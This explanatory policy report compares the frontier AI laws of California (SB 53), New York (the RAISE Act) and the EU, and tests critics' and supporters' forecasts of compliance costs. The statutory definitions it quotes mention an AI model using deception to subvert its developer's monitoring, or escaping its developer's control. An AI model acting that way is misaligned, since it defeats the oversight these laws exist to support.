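# Predicted and observed compliance burdens of frontier AI laws in California, New York and the European Union

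## What do the three regimes require, and of whom?

Frontier AI laws regulate the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. California and New York both enacted one in 2025, and the European Union regulates such models under its broader AI Act. All three regimes require developers to document how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents to a public authority. Opponents forecast high compliance costs, company departures and slower innovation. Checking those forecasts has to start with what the laws require and whom they cover, because a law that applies to a few rich firms cannot impose the same costs as one that applies to every start-up.

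All three regimes identify the models they cover by the amount of computation used in training, measured in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. Training computation is a crude measure of capability, but developers can estimate it before training begins. California and New York set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The EU presumes that a model belongs in its top category above 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the states' threshold, and applies lighter duties from roughly 10^23 FLOP.

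### California: SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025 (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). This made California the first state with a statute specifically on frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

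The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, sorts firms into two tiers. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP, including the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Because the test is revenue, a lab that has raised billions from investors but sells little stays in the lower tier. A small lab can still fall in the upper tier if its parent company has enough revenue.

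Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. Developers can publish the same information in a system card or model card, the technical document often released alongside a model, instead of a separate report.

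The safety framework is the most demanding duty on paper, and it applies only to large frontier developers. Each must publish a document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The statute lists ten topics the document must cover, including the capability thresholds at which the company considers a model dangerous, the mitigations it then applies, its use of third-party assessors, its protection of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) and the risks from its internal use of its models. The company chooses the thresholds and mitigations, but violating its own framework is illegal, which might lead a cautious legal department to promise less.

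Large frontier developers must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

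The duty to report incidents falls on every frontier developer, and it covers only what the statute defines as a *critical safety incident*:

- unauthorised access to, or modification or theft of, model weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

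The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, which may be the police. The definition is narrow, so most firms will probably file rarely or never. Monitoring for incidents costs more than reporting them, and a firm pays for it whether or not one occurs.

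SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but its new section covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Frontier developers may not punish these employees for disclosing, with reasonable cause, a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and must notify them of their rights. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to the person who used it, and brief officers and directors every quarter.

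Only large frontier developers face civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them. Smaller frontier developers also have transparency and incident-reporting duties, but this statute sets no civil penalty for breaching them. An employee could still sue a smaller developer for retaliation and recover attorney's fees.

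### New York: the RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies only from 1 January 2027, so any money firms spend on it before then is for preparation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original text with a rather different one.

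The final version of the act, set out in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, follows California's closely, in many places word for word. It uses the same thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million and the same definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. Large frontier developers will have to publish a safety framework on the same ten topics and review it yearly. All frontier developers will have to publish a transparency report with each new model, and can use a system card for this, as in California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's guide to the amended act, notes that a company that only uses, hosts or builds applications on other developers' models is not a frontier developer, which matters for start-ups.

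The differences from California are few, and several of them bear on cost.

Developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. The 72 hours will start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger to life is the same as California's. The 72-hour deadline leaves little time for an internal investigation before the first filing, though the developer may amend its report later.

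Large frontier developers will also have to register by filing a disclosure statement with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. Each must name its significant owners and three contacts, and renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the facts change. No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. The department will divide the office's running costs among these firms pro rata. The statute does not set the fee, which will depend on how large the office grows and the number of firms paying. The state has already opened registration, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November.

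The attorney general will be able to sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Failure to file the disclosure statement, or to correct false information in it, can cost a further $1,000 a day. The act gives private parties no right to sue, and unlike SB 53 it has no whistleblower section. It exempts accredited New York colleges and universities for their academic research.

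New York's burden is harder to forecast than California's because one clause lets the new office write regulations and consider further reporting or publication requirements that it finds would promote safety and transparency. The duties that take effect in January 2027 could therefore grow without another vote of the legislature.

### The European Union: a binding Act and a voluntary Code

In the EU, the AI Act is legally binding and the Code of Practice is voluntary. The Act imposes duties on every *provider* of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the firm that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. This applies wherever the firm is based. Under the rule of thumb in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text.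 There is no revenue test. A company that modifies another firm's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, so ordinary fine-tuning does not make a company a provider.

All such providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties, but they must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the training summary.

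Heavier duties apply to a *general-purpose AI model with systemic risk*, the EU's category for the most capable models, including open-source ones. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP falls into this category, and the Commission can designate others. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model should not be classified this way. If the classification stands, the provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; and secure the model and the hardware it runs on.

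These obligations are broad, and the Code of Practice translates them into specific steps. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Providers have the same legal duties whether or not they sign, but signatories can show compliance with the Act by following the Code, while others must persuade the Commission that their own methods are adequate. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), tells companies that signing will reduce their administrative burden. This is a forecast by the body that wants them to sign, and it compares signing with other ways of complying, so it does not indicate the total burden of compliance.

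The Code has three chapters, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises measure by measure.

The *transparency* chapter applies to all providers of general-purpose models except those of open-source models without systemic risk. It supplies a standard form for details such as the model's architecture, training data and energy use. Signatories keep the documentation for at least ten years and normally have 14 days to answer requests from companies building on the model.

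The *copyright* chapter also applies to all providers. Signatories agree to collect only lawfully accessible material when crawling the web, respect site owners' machine-readable opt-outs, take technical measures against infringing output, and handle complaints from rights holders. Neither American statute has comparable provisions.

The *safety and security* chapter applies only to the few providers of models with systemic risk, and it sets out by far the longest list of tasks of the three regimes. A signatory writes a safety framework, as in California, but must finish it at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and give an unredacted copy within five business days to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The signatory defines measurable tiers of risk with safety margins, and goes ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Before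 release, it submits a model report with its risk analysis and test results. After release, it gives a sufficient number of independent evaluators free access to the model and reports serious incidents on tight deadlines, such as two days when critical infrastructure is affected. A company can sign this chapter alone, as xAI did.

The EU duties began a year before the Commission could enforce them. Providers have had to comply since 2 August 2025 for new models, but have until 2 August 2027 for models that were already on the market when the duties began. During the first year the AI Office relied on technical discussions with providers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require mitigations, and have a model restricted or recalled. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the Act, postponed the separate rules for high-risk AI systems. Lawfare's *How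 Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explained, while that amendment was being negotiated, that the delay did not directly affect the AI Office's powers over these models.

The text in the European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. A provider can be fined for answering a request for information inadequately. The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. However, the European Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it prefers to start with discussion and use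 its formal powers when that is not enough.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Applies from** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 |
| **Lower tier** | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP | About 10^23 FLOP |
| **Upper tier** | Same, plus revenue over $500 million | Same, plus revenue over $500 million | Over 10^25 FLOP, or designation |
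| **Safety framework** | Public; upper tier | Public; upper tier | To the AI Office, under the Code; upper tier |
| **Document for each model** | Public transparency report | Public transparency report | Technical documentation and public training summary; upper tier adds a model report under the Code |
| **Incident deadline** | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Without undue delay; the Code sets deadlines by severity |
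| **Whistleblowers** | Statutory protection | No section in the act | Protections among the Code's commitments |
| **Registration and fee** | None | Upper tier | No fee; upper tier notifies the Commission |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation; upper tier only | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; upper tier only | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

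### Compliance burden and incremental cost

A law's *compliance burden* is everything that the firms it covers spend or lose because of it: staff time, outside advice, fees, fines, delays and products they give up. It is a gross figure, with nothing subtracted for accidents the law may prevent. Fines are likely to be a small part of the burden in California and New York. California's maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as a large frontier developer, and far less for the biggest companies. In the European Union, the maximum fine could be a serious expense by itself.

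The *incremental cost* is the part of the burden that a firm would not have borne without the law. It can be much smaller than the total burden, as with the safety framework. For example, one large frontier developer in California might already have published a framework voluntarily, with staff to maintain it and run the tests it describes, while another had neither and wrote its first framework because SB 53 required one. Even if the documents were equally long and the teams equally expensive, nearly all of the second company's expense would be incremental. The first company's incremental cost would be limited to what the statute added: covering any of the ten topics its framework had missed, publishing a justification for each material change, and having lawyers read every sentence because a broken promise can now bring a penalty.

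Both legislatures thought the first company's situation was typical. The findings at the head of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act state that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. If that is right, these laws cost the leading firms much less than the total cost of running a safety team. However, these findings are not measurements, and they come from supporters of the laws.

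It is also impossible to observe directly what a firm would have done without the laws. Some companies may have written their voluntary frameworks partly because they expected regulation, in which case some of that earlier expense is attributable to the laws. Others might have let their frameworks lapse under competitive pressure, so the cost of maintaining them becomes increasingly attributable to the laws over time. The regimes also overlap. A framework that a firm wrote for the EU's Code makes California's requirement cheaper to meet, so the cost of each law depends partly on which one the firm had to satisfy first.

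Official data will not soon show what compliance costs, because neither state law requires companies to disclose their spending on it. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce annual reports from 1 January 2027, but these will cover safety incidents.

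## What did critics and supporters predict?

Companies, trade groups and legislators made most of their forecasts about SB 53 and the RAISE Act between June and November 2025. Nearly all of them had something to gain or lose. Legislators rewrote both bills several times, so the forecasts were often about different drafts, which makes them hard to score. If someone predicted that a strict draft would drive companies away, and the state then enacted a mild one, the fact that companies stayed is little evidence against the prediction.

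California's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote that SB 1047 would have required outside audits, banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, and allowed fines for a first offence of up to 10% of the cost of a model's training computation. SB 53 does not require audits or ban releases. The most detailed industry objections to SB 53 address the version of 5 September 2025, which is close to the one Newsom signed.

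In New York, early drafts of the RAISE Act required annual independent audits and tied fines to a company's spending on computation. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computation for frontier models, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The act that applies from January 2027 differs from all of these earlier versions.

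Few of these forecasts can be checked, because few name a quantity, an event or a date that outsiders could observe. Many say only that a law "could" do some harm or "risks" doing it, which no outcome can contradict.

### Compliance would be costly

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents large technology companies, made the most specific criticisms of SB 53 in a joint letter, quoted in the committee's analysis of 11 September 2025. They called a $1 million fine excessive for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. They also argued that quarterly summaries of internal risk assessments were unnecessary and that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days of an incident. The bill already let developers amend a report later, which partly answers the last objection.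 The quoted passages don't estimate the cost of compliance, but the concern about fines can be checked by seeing whether any developer is penalized for a clerical error.

An analyst writing for Chamber of Progress, another technology trade group, called SB 53 a "compliance minefield", according to Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*. The phrase implies that firms will struggle to work out what the law requires, but it gives no threshold for how much difficulty would be excessive.

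The forecasts for New York were broader. Tech:NYC (2025), a trade group that represents companies such as Google and Meta, said on 18 June that the RAISE Act and several other bills would impose "heavy compliance burdens", especially on start-ups and smaller companies. It also said the bills would prevent industries such as finance and medicine from adopting AI. Because the statement covers several bills, it does not show how much of the burden Tech:NYC expected from the RAISE Act.

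Eight organisations, including CCIA, Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, and one individual signed a letter to New York's legislative leaders, which the free-market think tank R Street Institute published as *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. They predicted that reviews before release would cause "friction and delay", and singled out the annual audits and the fines tied to spending on computation and to headcount. The final act contains neither the audits nor that way of setting fines.

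Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, another free-market think tank, criticized a similar draft on 11 June 2025 in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025). He argued that its duties overlapped, because a separate legal test of whether releasing a model was reasonable seemed redundant if an independent auditor had already certified the company's protocols. He was also one of the few critics to offer a number, an estimate of the hours of work involved.

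### Start-ups would be crushed

The American Innovators Network made the strongest version of this claim. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, backs the network. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that the network had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in New York in 2025 and spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other bills. Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) reported that Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator were also backing the campaign for a veto.

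The American Innovators Network said the act would "crush small startups" in *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, a web page urging Hochul to veto the June 2025 text. It argued that the $100 million threshold counted spending over a company's whole life, so "every startup will eventually be covered". It added that the act would cover models costing only $5 million if their developers had distilled them from a larger model, meaning they had trained them to imitate it.

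The network was right that spending would accumulate, but it left out a condition. The blogger thezvi, in *RTFB*, quoted the bill's definition, under which a frontier model had to use more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million in computation, or be distilled from such a model at a cost above $5 million. Most start-ups build on other companies' models and will never spend that much on training, but a few might. Transformer noted that the June text would probably have covered Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that appeared to be doing large training runs without earning revenue. Anyone can check the forecast by counting the start-ups that cross the threshold. However, the final act uses a revenue test for its heavier duties, so that count would not show how many start-ups face them.

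Andreessen Horowitz published a more careful argument on 2 September. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) argued that a large company can spread new paperwork across hundreds of lawyers, while a start-up often has no general counsel. It cited a study of Europe's privacy law which found that profits fell by 12% at small companies and by less than 5% at large ones. This is evidence that rules with fixed costs can favour incumbents. But the privacy law applies to businesses of every size, while most duties in SB 53 and the final RAISE Act apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The essay addressed the June version of the RAISE Act, and its main Californian example was AB 1018, a bill on discriminatory automated decisions, rather than SB 53.

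After Newsom signed SB 53, Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) warned that it "risks squeezing out startups" and entrenching the biggest companies, according to a newsletter from Project Liberty. The firm had made a similar prediction about SB 1047 in a letter to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, saying it would hinder innovation and investment (a16z, 2024). SB 53 was far narrower than SB 1047, so the similar forecasts probably reflect a general view of regulation more than the text of either bill.

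Other opponents, the three business groups behind the joint letter, objected that SB 53 was too lenient on small developers of dangerous models. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small firms can build powerful models. CCIA signed both this letter and the one warning that the RAISE Act would hit "upstart" developers hardest. Those two positions can be reconciled because the bills had different thresholds, but the objection that SB 53 is too lenient on small developers contradicts the claim that it would overburden them.

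### Companies would leave

Forecasts that companies would leave New York are among the easiest to check, because departures are easier to observe than burdens. National Law Review's *The Coming Battle Over New York's RAISE Act* (2025) reported Chamber of Progress's claim that passing the act would amount to "an eviction notice" for the state's AI start-ups, as well as critics' claims that AI companies might leave or stop offering products to New Yorkers. The American Innovators Network predicted that the act would drive businesses out of the state. The coalition letter contained a milder warning that companies "may hesitate" to deploy advanced tools there.

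The network also warned that "hundreds of thousands" of New York jobs were at risk, while the figure in advertisements that Transformer quoted was "thousands". Neither figure came with a date or a method.

Leaving New York might not have let companies escape the act. As Perault and Ramaswamy complained, the June text applied to any model deployed in the state, even if its developer was based and did all its training elsewhere. A developer that moved its offices to Texas would have the same duties as before. It could escape them only by keeping its models out of New York, which they argued would be nearly impossible for open-source developers, who cannot control where others use their models. So if the critics were right about the act's reach, withheld products are a better test of whether companies tried to escape it than moved offices. The network also suggested that investors might prefer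 states with lighter rules, so capital and talent could gradually leave even if no company gained legally by moving.

### Development would slow and China would gain

In August 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane, wrote to Newsom to warn against creating a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation" (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). CEQA is a 1970 law that many people blame for making it hard to build housing in the state. Lehane predicted that California could fall behind other states or countries, and that Chinese companies would benefit because they were unlikely to obey state laws that burdened their American competitors.

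The letter does not mention SB 53. In it, OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the Code and was already working with the federal agency, so this would have spared it a separate set of duties. In a public summary, OpenAI (2025) wrote that large firms can absorb compliance costs that early-stage teams often cannot. SB 53's heavier duties apply only to large firms, which can bear the cost by OpenAI's own account.

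OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047 but welcomed SB 53 after Newsom signed it. OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener in favour of federal rules instead of SB 1047, and Meta said the bill would discourage small businesses, according to Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. After the signing of SB 53, OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created a path towards harmonisation with the federal government, and Meta called the law "a positive step", according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53, according to Fortune (2026).

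Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, predicted a slowdown on the other side of the country. Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Safety or Innovation Freeze*, which CCIA runs, published his argument that the June text of the RAISE Act would substantially discourage innovation and open-source development. He thought that open-source developers would suffer most because they have little contact with their users and so cannot police misuse. (Ebers describes independent audits in one passage as something legislators were lobbying to add, and in another as part of the act.)

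None of these authors said how much the laws would slow development. Even if they had, the effect would be hard to isolate, because chips, capital and export controls also affect the race between American and Chinese developers. A company's public statement that it delayed or cancelled a model because of one of these laws would be better evidence than any national trend.

### A patchwork of state laws would multiply costs

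When Newsom signed SB 53, the American Innovators Network's main objection was that a company operating nationwide might have to satisfy 50 different sets of rules (*“Little Tech” Responds to Governor Newsom Signing SB 53 Into Law*, 2025). In its summary, OpenAI cited about 1,000 AI bills then before state legislatures. That number overstates the problem for frontier developers, since most of those bills dealt with other subjects.

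The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, included national figures for lost jobs and output in its forecast. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the Chamber on 18 November, calculated them by extending the projected effects of Colorado's SB-205 to the whole country. Even if correct, the figures are forecasts about a different kind of law from SB 53 and the RAISE Act. SB-205 concerns algorithmic discrimination and applies to businesses that merely use AI. Crenshaw and Richards gave the example of a coffee shop owner who thinks twice about using AI to expand across state lines, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would cover a coffee shop.

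Others expected the frontier laws to converge. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025), of the Carnegie Endowment, found in July that the three leading frontier bills already shared a core of transparency rules, with some notable differences. A CCIA official quoted in the Daily Journal's *California's AI laws are setting national trend* later observed that New York was starting to mirror California. SB 53 overrides local rules on frontier models and lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept equivalent federal standards in place of the state's.

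The number of separate documents, deadlines and filings would therefore be a better measure of compliance burden than the number of state laws. A company can write and post a single framework for ten states that require the same one, but it has to do the work twice if two states have conflicting requirements.

### The normal-technology objection

Rinehart and Ebers also objected on principle to relying on model developers to prevent misuse, because developers can do little about what others do with a model. Ebers still wanted baseline duties for developers, such as adversarial testing, alongside duties for businesses and users further down the chain. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest argument that misuse is better stopped downstream. The essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute,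 treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing. An attacker gathers an employee's personal details from social media, asks a model for a persuasive email, and uses the reply to steal a password. The model receives only the request for an email, which could equally have come from a marketing department, so it can't refuse attackers without also refusing honest users. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences have to come downstream, from email filters, browser protections and staff training. They make a similar argument about biological weapons, where they prefer screening purchases of dangerous materials.

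If they are right, a legal duty to make models safe costs developers money but does very little to protect the public. Rinehart quoted them to make this point against the RAISE Act. Ebers added the economic argument that the law should place each duty on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, which is often a company that adapts or deploys the model and knows what it is for.

However, Narayanan and Kapoor do not oppose transparency laws. Their essay lists transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protections among the policies that would help however AI turns out. It generally favors regulating the use of AI over its development, but explicitly makes an exception for transparency, and it calls the choice between regulation and innovation a false one. In November 2025 they and the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has superintelligence arriving within a few years, signed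 *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. The signatories agreed that frontier developers should have to disclose their safety measures and that independent auditors should regularly evaluate their systems. This goes further than either state law, and the coalition letter had attacked audits.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, argues against restricting what AI companies can release and again names transparency and auditing as common ground. These essays endorse neither state law by name, but their reasoning seems compatible with most of SB 53. It counts more strongly against the release ban in the June version of the RAISE Act, and may also count against the similar condition in the EU's Code.

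The claim that such duties protect little is hard to test. A clear counterexample would be a case where a developer caught a serious misuse because of a required assessment, after downstream defences had missed it. A lack of known cases would be weak evidence for the claim, because California keeps incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments confidential.

### What supporters predicted

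Supporters also had interests. Alex Bores, the assembly member who wrote the RAISE Act, was running for Congress and told Tech Brew (*New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill*, 2025) that AI policy helped him stand out from the other candidates. In a statement that Rinehart quoted, Bores had said the act would not require many changes from what the vast majority of AI companies were already doing. In the Tech Brew interview, he called it "light-touch" and summarised it as a duty to design a safety plan and stick to it.

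This summary undersold the bill he was defending. Transformer pointed out that the June text required companies to describe "reasonable" protections, often in detail, and prohibited the release of models that failed the bill's risk test. His summary fits the later, amended act better. Jack Clark of Anthropic, which has been open to regulation, called some of the bill's key definitions "overly broad/unclear", according to Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*. Unclear definitions can be expensive even for a company with good safety practices.

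Bores also predicted a benefit that seems to conflict with the claim that the act would require few changes. In Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, he described one company that tests a model for six months and loses customers to a rival that tests for three, until both cut their testing further. He expected the act to stop this, but preventing the shorter test would delay the rival's launch by three months. Both predictions can be true only if few companies are cutting their testing short yet, in which case the burden would start low and grow as competition intensified.

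Bores partly agreed with critics about a patchwork of state laws. He said that 50 different sets of rules would be bad if they lasted, and that he would consider it a failure if the RAISE Act were still the only standard in five or ten years.

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the last major amendments. It predicted that the bill would formalise practices that it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already followed, and would spare start-ups unnecessary burdens. It also argued that without a law, companies might weaken their safety programmes to compete. Its forecast of modest costs is somewhat more credible because it would have to pay for its own compliance. But it also stood to gain, because less forthcoming rivals would have to spend more to comply with a law that makes every large developer publish what Anthropic already publishes.

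The American Innovators Network agreed that many developers already follow safety protocols, but concluded that the RAISE Act would duplicate them and add bureaucracy. The main disagreement is about how much burden the Act would add to what developers already do.

Governor Newsom's office said SB 53 would help California boost innovation and protect the public, but did not say how to measure either. The free-market Reason Foundation, which had criticised the RAISE Act, made the more modest claim in *California's AI law works by staying narrow* that SB 53 was narrow enough to leave room for experimentation.

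Some safety advocates expected SB 53 to demand too little. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warned that, because the law does not require outside verification, the state might enforce it only in "fairly egregious cases". It added that a company could admit to doing almost nothing about a risk, or drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. The group wanted stricter federal rules, so it had a reason to stress the law's weakness, as business groups had a reason to stress its cost.

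### Forecasts and tests

| Forecast | Author and date | Text addressed | Checkable? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A paperwork error could bring a $1 million fine | CCIA, TechNet and California Chamber of Commerce, September 2025 | SB 53, 5 September version | Yes | Years of enforcement with no penalty for a clerical error |
| Heavy compliance burdens, especially for small firms | Tech:NYC, June 2025 | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025, with other bills | No: no amount | Low added costs at covered firms and none at small ones |
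| Every start-up will eventually be covered | American Innovators Network, 2025 | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Yes | Most start-ups stay below the thresholds as they grow |
| Start-ups squeezed out | Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz, 2025 | SB 53 as signed | Partly: no amount | Californian AI start-ups keep forming and raising money at the same rate as those elsewhere |
| An "eviction notice" for start-ups | Chamber of Progress, June 2025 | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Yes | No start-up leaves New York because of the act |
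| Companies hesitate to deploy in New York | Coalition letter published by R Street Institute, 2025 | RAISE Act, early draft | Yes | New models reach New York at the same time as other states |
| California falls behind and Chinese firms gain | Lehane, August 2025 | No bill named | Partly: many other causes | Leading developers stay, and none delays a model because of state law |
| Less open-source development | Martin Ebers, 2025 | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Partly: no amount | Covered developers keep releasing open models as often as before |
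| 50 different compliance regimes | American Innovators Network, September 2025 | SB 53 as signed | Yes | Few states legislate, or they accept the same documents |
| Large national losses of jobs and output | Crenshaw and Richards, November 2025 | Colorado's SB-205 | Yes, but for another kind of law | Nothing in the record of the frontier laws |
| Duties on developers alone protect little | Rinehart and Ebers, 2025 | RAISE Act, draft and June 2025 versions | Barely | A required assessment stops a misuse that downstream defences missed |
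| Few changes for most companies | Alex Bores, by June 2025 | RAISE Act, early draft | Yes | Most covered companies have to add staff, tests or delays |
| The law formalises existing practice | Anthropic, September 2025 | SB 53, 5 September version | Yes | Companies substantially rebuild their safety programmes to comply |
| The law stops companies from cutting back on safety | Bores and Anthropic, 2025 | RAISE Act and SB 53 | Partly: needs a comparison | Covered companies weaken their commitments anyway |
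| Enforcement only in egregious cases | Americans for Responsible Innovation, November 2025 | SB 53 as signed | Yes | California penalises a minor or moderate breach |
| SB 53 boosts innovation | Office of the Governor of California, September 2025 | SB 53 as signed | No: no measure | A company drops a project because of the law |

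## How were the cost estimates made, and how reliable are such estimates?

Few critics or supporters quantified the cost of complying with a frontier AI law. Those who did made *ex-ante* estimates, meaning estimates made before a rule applies, so they had no compliance records to use. They listed the tasks a law would create, guessed how many hours or people each task would take, and multiplied by a wage. The estimates depend mostly on those guesses, and especially on assumptions about how much of the work a company would do anyway.

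### Hours guessed by language models

In June 2025, Will Rinehart had several leading language models read the RAISE Act bill and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply with it. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours for each later year. Rinehart described the first-year work as effectively a full-time job. At about 2,000 working hours per year, the first-year range is roughly 0.5 to 1.4 full-time jobs.

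At an assumed wage of $200 an hour, the estimated hours would cost $214,000 to $562,000 in the first year and $56,000 to $320,000 in each later year. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold in the final act, the first-year cost is between 0.04% and 0.11% of revenue. Rinehart elsewhere found a market rate of $395 an hour for some software engineers, which would raise the top of the first-year range to $1.1 million, or 0.22% of revenue. These sums are small for the companies concerned, although Rinehart was arguing that the bill imposed a heavy set of requirements.

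Estimates in staff hours leave out the fees for outside audits, which the draft given to the models still required. They also leave out any revenue a company would lose by releasing a model later.

The method is new. Three months earlier, Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, told ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers at regulated companies, and compared their answers with official estimates for three rules. For one of these, a risk assessment under California's privacy law, state economists expected a business to spend 120 hours in the first year, while Claude and Grok estimated between 400 and 580. Rinehart took gaps like this as a sign that officials systematically underestimate compliance burdens.

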